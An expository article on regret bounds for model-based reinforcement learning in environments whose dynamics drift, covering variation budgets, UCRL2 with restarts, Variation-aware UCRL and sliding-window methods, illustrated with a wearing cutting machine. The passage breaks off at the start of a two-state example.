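# Regret bounds for model-based reinforcement learning in drifting environments

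## Learning a model of an environment that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions, observes what happens and what reward follows, and adjusts its later choices. A model-based learner uses its experience to estimate how the environment responds to each action, then plans with that estimate. Most of the theory assumes that the environment does not change, so old observations remain useful and a learner that keeps all of them gets a steadily more accurate model.

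The dynamics of real machines can change over time. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, give the examples of robots whose hardware degrades and vehicles that carry changing loads, where a model fitted to the whole history is biased toward how the system used to behave. Theorists study how much reward a learner must lose because of such drift, given how much the environment changes. Their results are regret bounds, which are proved upper limits on the reward lost over a given number of steps. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) describes the dominant approach as assuming a limit on either the total change or the number of changes, and combining optimistic planning with some way of forgetting old data.

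Papers in this field use $V$, $\Delta$ or $P$ for the total amount of change. Below, we use $B$ for this total, $T$ for the number of steps, $S$ for states, $A$ for actions and $W$ for the number of recent steps the learner keeps.

### A machine that wears

Take a cutting machine that is either aligned or misaligned. While it is aligned, the controller can run it fast, which earns 0.9 units of reward per step and knocks it out of alignment with probability 5%, or slowly, which earns 0.7 and carries a 1% risk. Once misaligned, it can go on cutting badly for 0.3 per step, or stop for servicing, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 25% at each step. (The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic on them comes from no paper.)

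This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an average reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Running fast and servicing the machine when necessary keeps it aligned five steps in six and earns 0.75 per step in the long run, so it is a better policy than running slowly, which earns about 0.67.

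The controller does not know these probabilities, so it estimates them by counting. Its estimate of the rewards and transition probabilities is its world model. Suppose it has run fast 400 times and seen 20 misalignments. The estimated risk is then 5%, and an interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about 3% to 7%. Doing the same for every state and action gives a confidence set, which contains all MDPs consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level.

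From the set, the controller plans with the model whose best policy has the highest average reward in UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) present in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It then follows that policy. This principle is called optimism. An action with little data has a wide interval, so the chosen model gives it a generous estimate and the planner tries it. Either the reward is as high as estimated, or the trial produces data that shrink the interval.

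The environment drifts if the bearings age and the risk of running fast rises from 5% to 15%. This ageing must depend on time and not on how hard the controller drives the machine, because the theory assumes that changes are independent of the policy. Wear caused by the controller would belong in the state. At 15% risk, the fast policy earns 0.56 per step and the slow one still earns 0.67, so the slow policy is now better. The two policies earn the same at a risk of about 8%.

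A controller that keeps all its data is slow to detect a change in risk. Suppose the risk of misalignment jumps to 15%, and the next 100 fast runs produce 15 misalignments. Pooled with the earlier 400 runs, that makes 35 in 500, or 7%, with a confidence interval of roughly 5% to 9%. The true risk is far outside this interval, and running fast still looks like the better choice at the estimated risk. Iten and colleagues describe the same problem in the statistical models they use for continuous control. The model's variance measures sampling uncertainty on the assumption that nothing has changed, so it can be small while the prediction error is large.

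More past data make the fault worse. Based on expected counts and the two-standard-error interval, an optimistic controller that started with no data at the jump would abandon the fast setting after about 120 fast runs. A controller that kept 400 old runs in its pool would need about 490 new ones, and one that kept 4,000 would need about 2,800.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, saw this pattern in simulation. The third of their learner's three options was mediocre, became the best at step 3,000, and became mediocre again at step 5,000. A standard optimistic algorithm that averages its whole history detected the improvement quickly, because it had rarely tried the third option and its confidence interval for that option was still wide. After the reversal, it took a very long time to return to the option that was best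 at the start, because it had by then collected plenty of evidence in favor of the third.

### Regret against a moving target

The older way of scoring a learner compares its total reward with that of the best single policy in hindsight. Under drift, a learner can have zero regret by this measure and still perform poorly. Suppose the fast setting carries a 5% risk for the first half of a million steps and a 15% risk for the second half. Always running fast earns an average of 0.656 per step and always running slowly earns 0.673, so a controller that always runs slowly matches the best fixed policy and has zero regret. A planner that knew the true risks would have run fast for the first half and slowly for the second, earning an average of 0.712. The difference over the million steps is about 38,500 units, and it would double if both halves were twice as long.

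Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, make the general point: the gap between the best fixed choice and the best sequence of choices can grow in proportion to $T$, so a small regret against a fixed choice guarantees nothing about performance against the sequence. The measure that the field uses instead is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a planner that knows the true environment at every moment. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

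$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\rho_t^{*}-\mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $\rho_t^{*}$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the environment froze as it is at step $t$. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare instead with the best total reward that any time-dependent policy can expect over the actual $T$ steps, changes included. That is the more natural benchmark, but the frozen version is easier to analyse because it splits into separate sums for separate stretches of time.

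Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. Jaksch and colleagues note that if rewards may change arbitrarily at every step, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against the best changing policy on every possible sequence. Any such guarantee must therefore assume some limit on the changes.

### Adding up the changes

The limit in most of this literature is a variation budget, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi brought to learning problems of this kind. It caps the sum of all one-step changes. An MDP has two sorts of quantity that can change, and each gets its own sum:

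$$B_r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|,\qquad B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|p_{t+1}(s'|s,a)-p_t(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

Each step adds to the reward budget $B_r$ the largest absolute change in reward at any state and action. It adds to the transition budget $B_p$ the largest L1 change in transition probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. In the machine, the chance of staying aligned at the fast setting falls from 0.95 to 0.85 while the chance of misalignment rises from 0.05 to 0.15, so the L1 change is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The total budget is $B=B_r+B_p$. Because each step counts the largest change at any state, a change at a state the controller never visits uses as much of the budget as an equal change at one it visits constantly.

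An alternative is to count changes and ignore their size. Garivier and Moulines did this for environments that stay constant for long periods and change at a number $L$ of unknown moments. The count is a sensible summary for a machine that breaks and gets repaired, but it is close to useless for one that wears gradually. If the risk of running fast climbs from 5% to 15% in equal increments over a million steps, $L$ is 999,999, although $B_p$ is the same 0.2 as for a single jump. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, call the count a looser measure for this reason.

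An early regret bound for MDPs with $L$ changes grows as $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which exceeds the total available reward once $L$ is close to $T$. (Ortner and colleagues say the bound breaks down at $L$ of order $T^{1/3}$, but this appears to be a mistake, since the bound is then of order $T^{7/9}$, which is still sublinear.) A bound in terms of $B$, the total size of the changes, remains informative however many changes there are, as long as $B$ is small.

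### Noise against staleness

The harm from drift is easiest to see in an environment with a single state. The learner's actions can't affect its next state, so it only has to choose among actions with unknown average rewards. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or arms.

Let the learner estimate each arm's reward from the last $W$ steps only. Two errors follow.

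Averaging only about $W$ noisy rewards gives an estimate with a sampling error of roughly $1/\sqrt{W}$. A learner that picks the arm with the best estimate loses at most a small multiple of that error at each step, so sampling noise adds about $T/\sqrt{W}$ to the regret over $T$ steps.

The average is stale because it includes observations up to $W$ steps old, so it can be wrong by as much as the rewards have drifted over the last $W$ steps. Each one-step change stays inside the window for $W$ steps and can add to the error at each of them. The changes sum to at most $B$ over the whole run, so staleness adds at most about $BW$ to the regret.

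A longer window lowers the noise and raises the staleness. Setting $T/\sqrt{W}=BW$ gives

$$W=\left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{2/3},\qquad \text{Regret}\approx B^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For $T$ = 1,000,000 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and $B$ = 10, the window is about 2,150 steps and the regret is about 21,500, or 2% of the maximum total reward. These figures and those in the table are calculated from the two terms, ignoring constants and logarithms, and are not results from a paper.

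| Window $W$ | Noise, $T/\sqrt{W}$ | Staleness, $BW$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 (ten times shorter) | 68,100 | 2,150 | 70,300 |
| 2,150 (balanced) | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,100 |
| 21,500 (ten times longer) | 6,800 | 215,000 | 222,000 |

A window ten times too short makes the sum of sampling error and staleness 1.6 times as large, while one ten times too long makes it about five times as large, because sampling error falls only as $1/\sqrt{W}$ and staleness grows in proportion to $W$. When the drift rate is uncertain, a window that is too short is therefore safer than one that is too long, at least by this calculation. At the balanced window, the rewards drift by about 0.02 across the window, which is also the size of the sampling error.

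If $B$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, the environment changes ever more slowly. Regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is then sublinear, and the loss per step vanishes. If a machine wears at a steady rate, however, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the loss per step settles at roughly $(B/T)^{1/3}$, or 2% in the example, for as long as the wear continues. Because of the cube root, halving this loss would require cutting the rate of wear to an eighth.

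Both parts of the argument come from work on bandits. Garivier and Moulines introduced the sliding-window algorithm, which averages each arm's rewards over the last $W$ plays, adds a larger margin for arms played less often in that window, and chooses the arm with the highest total. They proved that its regret is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, when the number of changes $L$ is known in advance and the reward gaps do not shrink with $T$. Counting changes gives a better guarantee than the budget formula when changes are few and large. For example, if a budget of 10 goes into 20 jumps of 0.5 each, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 4,500, while the budget formula gives 21,500.

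The budget and the rate of $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with an extra factor of $A^{1/3}$ for the number of arms, come from Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, who also proved that no policy can improve on that order. Their algorithm discards all its data and restarts at fixed intervals instead of using a sliding window, and the best interval is again of order $(T/B)^{2/3}$. The choice of forgetting method matters little here, since Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting older data all achieve the optimal order.

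Besbes and colleagues also measured how fast regret grew in simulation, averaging 20,000 runs for each setting on two arms whose rewards rise and fall in opposite phase. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew as $\sqrt{T}$, the measured exponent was 0.92, against a predicted 0.83. The formula correctly predicts that regret grows faster when the budget grows, but it underestimates the growth rate at horizons of a few thousand to 40,000 steps.

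The derivation also assumes that every arm has recent observations in the window, and the learner incurs regret to collect them. An arm that looked bad when last tried may have improved since, and the learner can't detect this from the rewards of the arm it is using. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the regret due to monitoring from the regret due to noise by considering noiseless rewards, where one observation reveals an arm's current value exactly. Even then, drift causes regret on the order of $\sqrt{ABT}$ when $B$ is at least 1, which is about 4,500 for two arms and the numbers above. Better sensors would therefore reduce regret in a drifting environment but not eliminate it.

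### What more states add

A bandit learner can try any arm at any time, but a learner in an MDP can try an action only in its current state, which depends on its earlier choices.

The controller collects data on servicing only while the machine is misaligned. Under the slow policy, the machine is misaligned about 4% of the time, so a window of 2,150 steps holds about 83 observations of that state. The sampling error for the servicing probability depends only on those 83 observations, which makes it about five times larger than in the one-state calculation. To get more data, the controller has to cause a misalignment, which takes time and reduces reward.

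Jaksch, Ortner and Auer measure the time by the diameter of the MDP:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under policy } \pi\big].$$

The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the learner uses the fastest policy for each pair. Getting from misaligned to aligned takes 4 steps on average. Getting from aligned to misaligned takes 20 at the original 5% risk, even at the fast setting, so $D$ is 20. An exploratory action can put the learner in a bad part of the environment, and returning can take up to $D$ steps on average, whereas a bad pull in a bandit wastes only one step.

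The diameter also determines how much a change in the transition probabilities can matter. A change in a reward alters the average reward by no more than its own size, but a change in a transition probability sends the learner to a different state, and the effects last until it returns. Ortner, Gajane and Auer prove that over the whole run the best achievable average reward moves by at most $B_r+D\,B_p$ in total. For the machine, this bound is 20 × 0.2 = 4, which is far too large for rewards that never exceed 1; the actual movement is 0.08. They point to a worst case in which the factor $D$ is unavoidable, so the bound cannot be tightened in general, but it can be very loose for a particular system.

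Travel time also affects the choice of benchmark. A planner with full foresight can move into position before a change, an advantage that the frozen benchmark $\rho_t^{*}$ does not include. Cheung and colleagues bound this advantage by $4(D+1)\sqrt{(B_r+2D\,B_p)\,T}$, which is less than the regret their theorems allow, so results remain comparable whether regret is measured against this planner or the frozen benchmark.

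A learner that discards old data needs a window $W$ well above $D$. Otherwise, the last observation of a remote state can drop out of the data before the learner has had time to return for another.

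## Restarting the learner on a schedule

The simplest way to discard old data is to delete all of it at set times and start again. In bandits, this already gives regret of the best possible order. In an MDP, each restart adds more regret, because the learner has to move through the environment again to rebuild its model. This added regret depends on how quickly the learner can learn a fixed environment, so the analysis starts with UCRL2, the algorithm that the schedule restarts.

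### UCRL2 in a fixed environment

UCRL2 takes as input the states, the actions and a small accepted probability $\delta$ that its guarantee fails. It does not need $T$ or $D$. It divides time into episodes and follows a single policy in each.

At the start of an episode, the learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state. Call this count $N(s,a)$. Its reward estimate $\hat r(s,a)$ is the average of the rewards it received there, and its transition estimate $\hat p(s'|s,a)$ is the fraction of those visits that led to $s'$. The confidence set contains every MDP whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy

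$$\big|\tilde r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}},\qquad \sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s'|s,a)-\hat p(s'|s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $N$ counts as 1 for an action the learner has never tried.

These intervals are much wider than the two-standard-error interval in the machine example because they have to hold for all states and actions at every step. Suppose the controller has run fast 400 times in its first 480 steps and seen 20 misalignments. With $\delta=0.05$, the confidence set allows an L1 error of 0.86 in the transition probabilities, so the estimated probability of each next state could be off by up to 0.43. The set therefore still includes the possibility that running fast never causes a misalignment. Excluding that possibility would take more than 42,000 fast runs.

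The planner then searches the confidence set for the most rewarding model and the best policy for it, using a method called extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration calculates $u_i(s)$, the most reward a learner can expect to collect in $i$ steps from state $s$, first for one step, then for two, and so on. The extended version treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action:

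$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{\hat r(s,a)+d_r(s,a)+\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $d_r(s,a)$ is the half-width of the reward interval, so every reward takes its highest plausible value, and $p$ ranges over the transition probabilities that the confidence set allows. To find the inner maximum, the planner ranks the states by $u_i$, adds half the allowed L1 error to the probability of reaching the best state, and subtracts the same amount from the worst ones. At the machine's fast setting, misalignment has a probability of only 0.05, and the planner moves all of it to the aligned state, so the optimistic model has no misalignments at that setting. The planner stops once one more step adds nearly the same reward in every state. That increment is the average reward of the optimistic model.

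The learner follows the resulting policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Jaksch and colleagues use this doubling rule to limit the number of episodes to $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$, which for the machine is at most 83 in a million steps. Infrequent policy changes help because each change can leave the learner in a state that suits the new policy badly, adding regret of up to $D$. Under drift, though, the rule adds a delay, since a controller that has completed 400,000 fast runs may complete another 400,000 before it plans again.

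In a fixed environment, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}.$$

The regret bound of about $DS\sqrt{AT}$ follows from the learner's optimism and the width of its confidence intervals. As long as the true MDP is in the confidence set, the optimistic model predicts at least as much reward as the best policy can earn, apart from a small planning error. The regret is therefore no larger than the gap between the predicted reward and the reward the learner gets, up to that error. Most of this gap comes from errors in the transition probabilities, which put the learner in worse states than the model predicts. One state can be worse than another by at most $D$ units of reward, because the learner could reach the better state in $D$ steps on average and would miss at most one unit per step. Each step therefore adds at most about $D$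 times the width of the transition interval to the regret, and this width is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. Adding up $1/\sqrt N$ over $T$ steps and $SA$ state-action pairs gives about $\sqrt{SAT}$, so the regret is at most about $D\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{SAT} = DS\sqrt{AT}$.

### Restarts for abrupt changes

For an environment that changes abruptly $L$ times and stays constant in between, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a fixed schedule, without trying to detect the changes. To bound the regret, they assume the maximum possible regret in every phase between restarts that contains a change, and apply the fixed-environment bound to the other phases.

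Suppose each phase lasts $(T/(L+1))^{2/3}$ steps. The phases with a change then add at most about $(L+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ to the regret. There are about $(L+1)^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ phases, and the regret in each phase without a change grows as the square root of the phase length, and this square root is $(T/(L+1))^{1/3}$. Multiplying the two gives $(L+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ again, so the regret from changes and the regret from relearning are of the same order.

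This phase length depends on $T$, which the learner usually does not know. The actual schedule avoids the problem by letting the phases grow. The learner restarts at steps $\lceil i^3/(L+1)^2\rceil$ for $i=1,2,3,\ldots$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret is at most

$$65\,(L+1)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\log(T/\delta)}.$$

With nine changes in a million steps, the schedule has about 460 restarts, and the last phases are about 6,500 steps long. At most nine phases contain a change, so nearly all the restarts throw away good data. If the learner knew the moments of change and restarted only then, its regret would be of order $\sqrt{(L+1)T}$, or about 3,200 without constants and logarithms. The schedule gives about 21,500 on the same reckoning, so not knowing when the changes happen makes the bound about seven times larger. (This comparison is arithmetic on the formulas and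 not a result from the paper.)

On the other hand, the learner needs to know very little. It needs $L$, but not the size of the changes or which phases they fall in, because the proof assumes the maximum regret throughout any phase that contains a change. This makes the bound useless for gradual wear, where the environment changes a little at every step, because every phase then contains a change and the proof assumes the maximum regret for the whole run.

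### Enlarging the intervals by the drift

To get a guarantee for gradual drift, the learner has to earn something in phases during which the environment changes. Ortner and colleagues achieve this with Variation-aware UCRL, which restarts a modified UCRL2. Write $B_{r,i}$ and $B_{p,i}$ for the drift in rewards and transitions within phase $i$. The modified confidence set is

$$\big|\tilde r-\hat r\big|\le B_{r,i}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(8SAt^3/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p-\hat p\big|\le B_{p,i}+\sqrt{\frac{8S\log(8SAt^3/\delta)}{N}},$$

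with the state and action left out for brevity, and with $t$ and $N$ counted from the last restart.

The extra terms account for outdated data. Averaging over visits from different times adds an error of at most the total drift in the phase, relative to the true value at any one step. With high probability, the enlarged set therefore contains every MDP that the environment passes through during the phase.

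Enlarging the set of models keeps the planning step optimistic. Extended value iteration can use any model in the set at each step, so the actual sequence of drifting environments is among its options. Its predicted reward over the whole phase is therefore at least that of the best time-dependent policy, minus at most $D$. Without the enlargement, the set might contain none of the true MDPs, and the proof would need a different argument.

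The machine example shows why restarts are useful even when the intervals are enlarged to allow for drift. Suppose the risk of running fast jumps from 5% to 15% in the middle of a phase. The L1 change is 0.2, so the planner may shift an extra 0.1 of probability toward the aligned state for every action. Even if enough data arrive after the jump to bring the estimated risk to 15%, the planner uses a risk of 5% and a servicing success rate of 35% instead of 25%. With those values, the fast policy earns 0.79 per step and the slow one 0.70, so the controller keeps running fast until the phase ends, although the slow policy is now better. After the restart, the old data are gone, the new phase has no drift, and the intervals are no longer enlarged, so with enough data the controller will find the slow policy.

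Phase $i$ lasts $\lceil i^2/B^2\rceil$ steps, where $B$ is the total budget for the run. For the machine, $B$ is 0.2, so the phases last 25, 100, 225 steps and so on. A run of a million steps has 49 phases, and the last ones last close to 60,000 steps. If $B$ is below $1/\sqrt T$, the first phase covers the whole run and the learner never restarts.

Ortner and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

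$$74\,B^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\log\!\Big(\frac{16S^2AT^5}{\delta}\Big)},$$

provided that the learner sets the enlargement in each phase to the true drift in that phase. The powers of $B$ and $T$ match the best possible rate for bandits, so no algorithm can improve on them.

### From a change in transitions to a change in reward

The proof needs a way to convert drift, which is a change in probabilities, into lost reward. Suppose two MDPs differ by at most $\Delta_r$ in any reward and by at most $\Delta_p$ in L1 distance in any transition probabilities. Then their best achievable average rewards differ by at most

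$$\Delta_r+D\,\Delta_p.$$

The earlier limit of $B_r+D\,B_p$ on the total movement of the best average reward is this result applied to each step and summed.

The argument for this uses the bias of each state, which is the extra total reward a learner can expect from starting there instead of in some reference state. Suppose the learner runs the original MDP's best policy in the changed MDP. At each step, it loses at most $\Delta_r$ in immediate reward, and the changed transitions lower the expected bias of the next state by at most $\Delta_p$ times the range of biases. The other changes in bias cancel along the way, except for the difference between the first and last states, which becomes negligible over a long run. The old policy therefore earns nearly its old average in the changed MDP, and the best policy for the changed MDP earns at least as much.

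The diameter enters as an upper limit on the range of head starts, by the same travel argument as for UCRL2. In the machine, the range is far smaller than the diameter of 20. Servicing takes four steps on average, and the controller forgoes 0.75 units in each, so being aligned is worth a head start of 3. The diameter comes from the opposite trip, which no controller would want to make quickly. Using 3 instead of 20 lowers the limit on the change in reward after the jump from 4 to 0.6, which is still well above the actual change of 0.08 but below the largest possible reward. Ortner and colleagues prove the result with the range of head starts, then replace the range with $D$ to get a bound that depends only on the transitions.

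### Adding up the phases

Consider first what happens if the learner enlarges its intervals but never restarts. Its regret is then at most

$$32\,DS\sqrt{AT\log\!\Big(\frac{8SAT^3}{\delta}\Big)}+2T\,(B_r+D\,B_p).$$

The first term is the regret from sampling noise, much as in the bound for UCRL2. The second is the regret from drift. It has a factor of 2 because the true environment can differ from the average in the data by the full drift, and the planner's model can differ from that average by the same amount in the opposite direction. The perturbation result converts these differences into lost reward at every step, so the term grows in proportion to $T$. For the machine, this term is 8 units per step, although no step can earn more than 1.

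Restarts shrink this term because each phase has only its own drift, and that drift does harm only for the length of the phase. Let $\theta_i$ be the length of phase $i$ and $B_i$ the drift in it. The drift terms add up to at most

$$2D\sum_i B_i\,\theta_i\;\le\;2D\,B\,\max_i\theta_i,$$

where equality would mean that all the drift falls in the longest phase. With phases of $i^2/B^2$ steps, a run of $T$ steps has about $(3B^2T)^{1/3}$ phases, and the longest is about $2(T/B)^{2/3}$ steps. The drift terms are therefore of order $D\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

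Sampling noise adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\theta_i}$ in each phase. For a given number of phases, the sum of these square roots is largest when all phases have the same length, so it is at most the square root of $T$ times the number of phases, which is again of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The phase length balances noise against staleness, as the window length does for the sliding-window bandit. In the proof, sampling noise contributes about 54 of the constant 74, and drift contributes about 19.

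### How large the bounds are

Suppose the environment changes by one millionth at every step for a million steps. Then $(L+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 1,000,000, which equals the largest possible total reward even before multiplying by the constant and the other factors, so the bound based on the change count is trivial. The total drift $B$ is 1, so $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 1% of the largest possible total reward.

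The two bounds are of the same order in the opposite case, where changes are few and large. Each change adds at most 3 to the budget $B$, 1 for rewards and 2 for transitions, so $B$ is never more than $3L$.

But 10,000 is the rate alone. The full bound also includes the constant, the factors for the size of the environment, and the logarithm. In about the smallest interesting case, with two states, two actions, a diameter of 2, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for a million steps is about 37 million, which is 37 times the most any policy could earn. A bound is informative only when it is below $T$, and the table gives the number of steps after which each bound meets this condition. These figures are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the papers.

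| Algorithm | Environment | Steps until the bound is below $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | fixed | 600,000 |
| UCRL2 with restarts | nine abrupt changes | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Variation-aware UCRL with restarts | total drift of 1 | 10¹¹ |

At one step per second, 10¹¹ steps take more than 3,000 years. The jump from the first row to the others comes mostly from the exponent on $T$. In a fixed environment, the bound is informative once $\sqrt T$ exceeds the remaining factors, which come to about 780. Under drift, $T^{1/3}$ has to exceed about 4,900, which requires a $T$ of about 10¹¹.

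The last row also assumes that the total drift stays at 1 however long the run lasts. If the environment keeps drifting by one millionth per step, the bound exceeds $T$ no matter how large $T$ is. In this small example, the bound would be informative only if the drift were less than about 10⁻¹¹ per step.

Actual regret may be far lower than the bound, because the constants come from proof steps that each allow for the worst case. A bound above $T$ is therefore no evidence that the algorithm performs badly. The theorem establishes how the guarantee scales with drift, time and the size of the environment, but it does not give an engineer a usable figure for how much reward a particular machine will lose.

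Better confidence intervals can reduce the bound's dependence on the number of states. Li (2021), in *Fundamental Limits of Reinforcement Learning in Environment with Endogeneous and Exogeneous Uncertainty*, also restarts the learner but bases the width of each interval on the observed variance, so transitions that almost never or almost always happen get narrow intervals. This replaces the factor $S\sqrt A$ with $\sqrt{\Gamma SA}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The constant rises from 74 to 155, and the bound gains a term of order $DS^2A$ that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The main term is about three times smaller than in the bound by Ortner and colleagues on a grid of 100 cells where each of four moves can end in at most five cells, but it is larger in the two-state example.

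The proof may have a gap. Li's algorithm adds the drift allowance separately to the interval for each possible next state, but the proof appears to include it only once for each state and action. Correcting this could multiply the drift part of the bound by up to $S$.

### Knowing the drift in every phase

The main weakness of Variation-aware UCRL is that it needs to know the drift in each phase to set that phase's confidence intervals, even though its schedule depends only on the total budget $B$. Cheung and colleagues highlight this requirement and contrast it with restart methods for bandits, which need only the total.

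An upper limit on the drift in each phase is enough, but the regret bound then depends on that limit. If the learner overestimates the drift in every phase by a factor of two, the drift part of the bound rises by half, because only the planner's share of the error doubles. This might be acceptable for a machine that wears at a known, steady rate, where the drift in a phase is the rate times the phase's length.

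Bounding the drift in each phase is much harder when its timing is unknown. If the learner knows only that the total drift is at most $B$, any phase might contain all of it, so the safe choice is to enlarge the intervals by $B$ in every phase. The drift term in the bound is then about $DB$ per step, so it again grows in proportion to $T$, and restarting no longer reduces it. For a single jump at an unknown time, the theorem requires the learner to know which phase will contain the jump. A learner with that information could do better by restarting when that phase ends and keeping its data the rest of the time.

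If the learner leaves the intervals as they are, it needs to know only the total budget, which it uses to set the schedule. Ortner and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this version, but with $D$ replaced by the largest diameter of any MDP that mixes true transition probabilities from different steps. That diameter can be infinite even when $D$ is small. They also doubt that methods for bandits with an unknown budget will carry over easily to MDPs, because the learner usually has to take steps to reach a particular state before it can try an action there.

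## Sliding windows and widened confidence sets

A learner that restarts on a schedule has almost no data just after each restart, even if the environment has not changed for a long time. A sliding window keeps the amount of data steady, because the learner drops its oldest step whenever it adds a new one. In *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018) added a sliding window to UCRL2 to get SW-UCRL.

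### A window in place of restarts

SW-UCRL uses the same estimates, confidence intervals and planner as UCRL2, but at the start of each episode it uses only data from the last $W$ steps. The episode ends when the learner has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in the $W$ steps before it. The visit counts from those earlier steps add up to at most $W$, so no episode lasts longer than $W$ steps. This removes the long delays that UCRL2's doubling rule can cause under drift.

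For an environment with $L$ abrupt changes, Gajane and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$2LW+66.12\left\lceil\frac{T}{\sqrt W}\right\rceil DS\sqrt{A\log(T/\delta)}.$$

The first term is the regret caused by changes in the environment. Old data stay in the window for $W$ steps after a change, and an episode that starts just before they drop out can run for another $W$ steps. Each change can therefore mislead the learner for at most $2W$ steps, and the bound counts the largest possible regret for each of them. The second term is the regret caused by sampling noise. Learning a fixed environment for $W$ steps adds regret of order $DS\sqrt{AW}$, and the run contains $T/W$ stretches of that length.

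The sum is smallest at

$$W=\left(\frac{16.53}{L}\,T\,DS\sqrt{A\log(T/\delta)}\right)^{2/3},$$

where the regret is at most

$$38.94\,L^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,(DS)^{2/3}\big(A\log(T/\delta)\big)^{1/3}.$$

The powers of $L$ and $T$ are the same as for UCRL2 with restarts, but the factor for the size of the environment falls from $DS\sqrt A$ to $(DS)^{2/3}A^{1/3}$. The bound improves because the window is longer for larger environments, whereas Jaksch and colleagues set their restart schedule from $L$ alone. Gajane and colleagues point out that a better schedule might improve the bound for restarts in the same way. However, the recommended window depends on $D$, which is seldom known.

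In the small case with two states, two actions, a diameter of 2 and nine changes, the new bound drops below $T$ after about 390 million steps, where the restart bound needs 7 × 10¹⁰. At one step per second, that is 12 years instead of more than 2,000. (This is arithmetic on the two formulas.)

Gajane and colleagues also compared SW-UCRL with two restarting versions of UCRL2 on 1,000 random problems with five states and three actions. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, with two or four changes at regular intervals. One version restarted on the schedule of Jaksch and colleagues, and the other restarted every $W$ steps, where $W$ is SW-UCRL's window size. SW-UCRL had the lowest average regret in both settings. The restarting versions were only slightly worse with two changes, but with four, the Jaksch schedule also had higher regret than restarting every $W$ steps. The plots run to a regret of about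 14,000 for two changes and 20,000 for four, out of a possible 100,000. The theoretical bound for two changes is more than a million, even at the smallest possible diameter.

It is unclear which window the experiment used. The paper replaces the unknown diameter with a lower bound of $\log_A S-3$, which is negative for five states and three actions. With a diameter of 1, the smallest possible for an MDP with several states, the formula gives windows of about 89,000 steps for two changes and 56,000 for four. The changes were only 50,000 and 25,000 steps apart, so after the first change, such a window would always have included data from before the latest change. The experiment shows that a window can compete with restarts, but it is weak evidence for the recommended length.

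### Two easy environments that average to a hard one

The bound for SW-UCRL depends on the number of changes, so it is as useless for gradual wear as the bound for restarts after abrupt changes. A guarantee for gradual drift has to cover windows whose data come from many slightly different environments.

Mixing data from different times is harmless in a bandit, because the average is off by at most the drift within the window. Cheung and colleagues show that it can do much more harm in an MDP, using an example with two states and two actions in each.

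The learner has two actions, a red button and a green button. In the first environment, green moves the learner to the other state and red does nothing, and the second environment swaps these effects. One press of the correct button always changes the state, so both environments have a diameter of 1.

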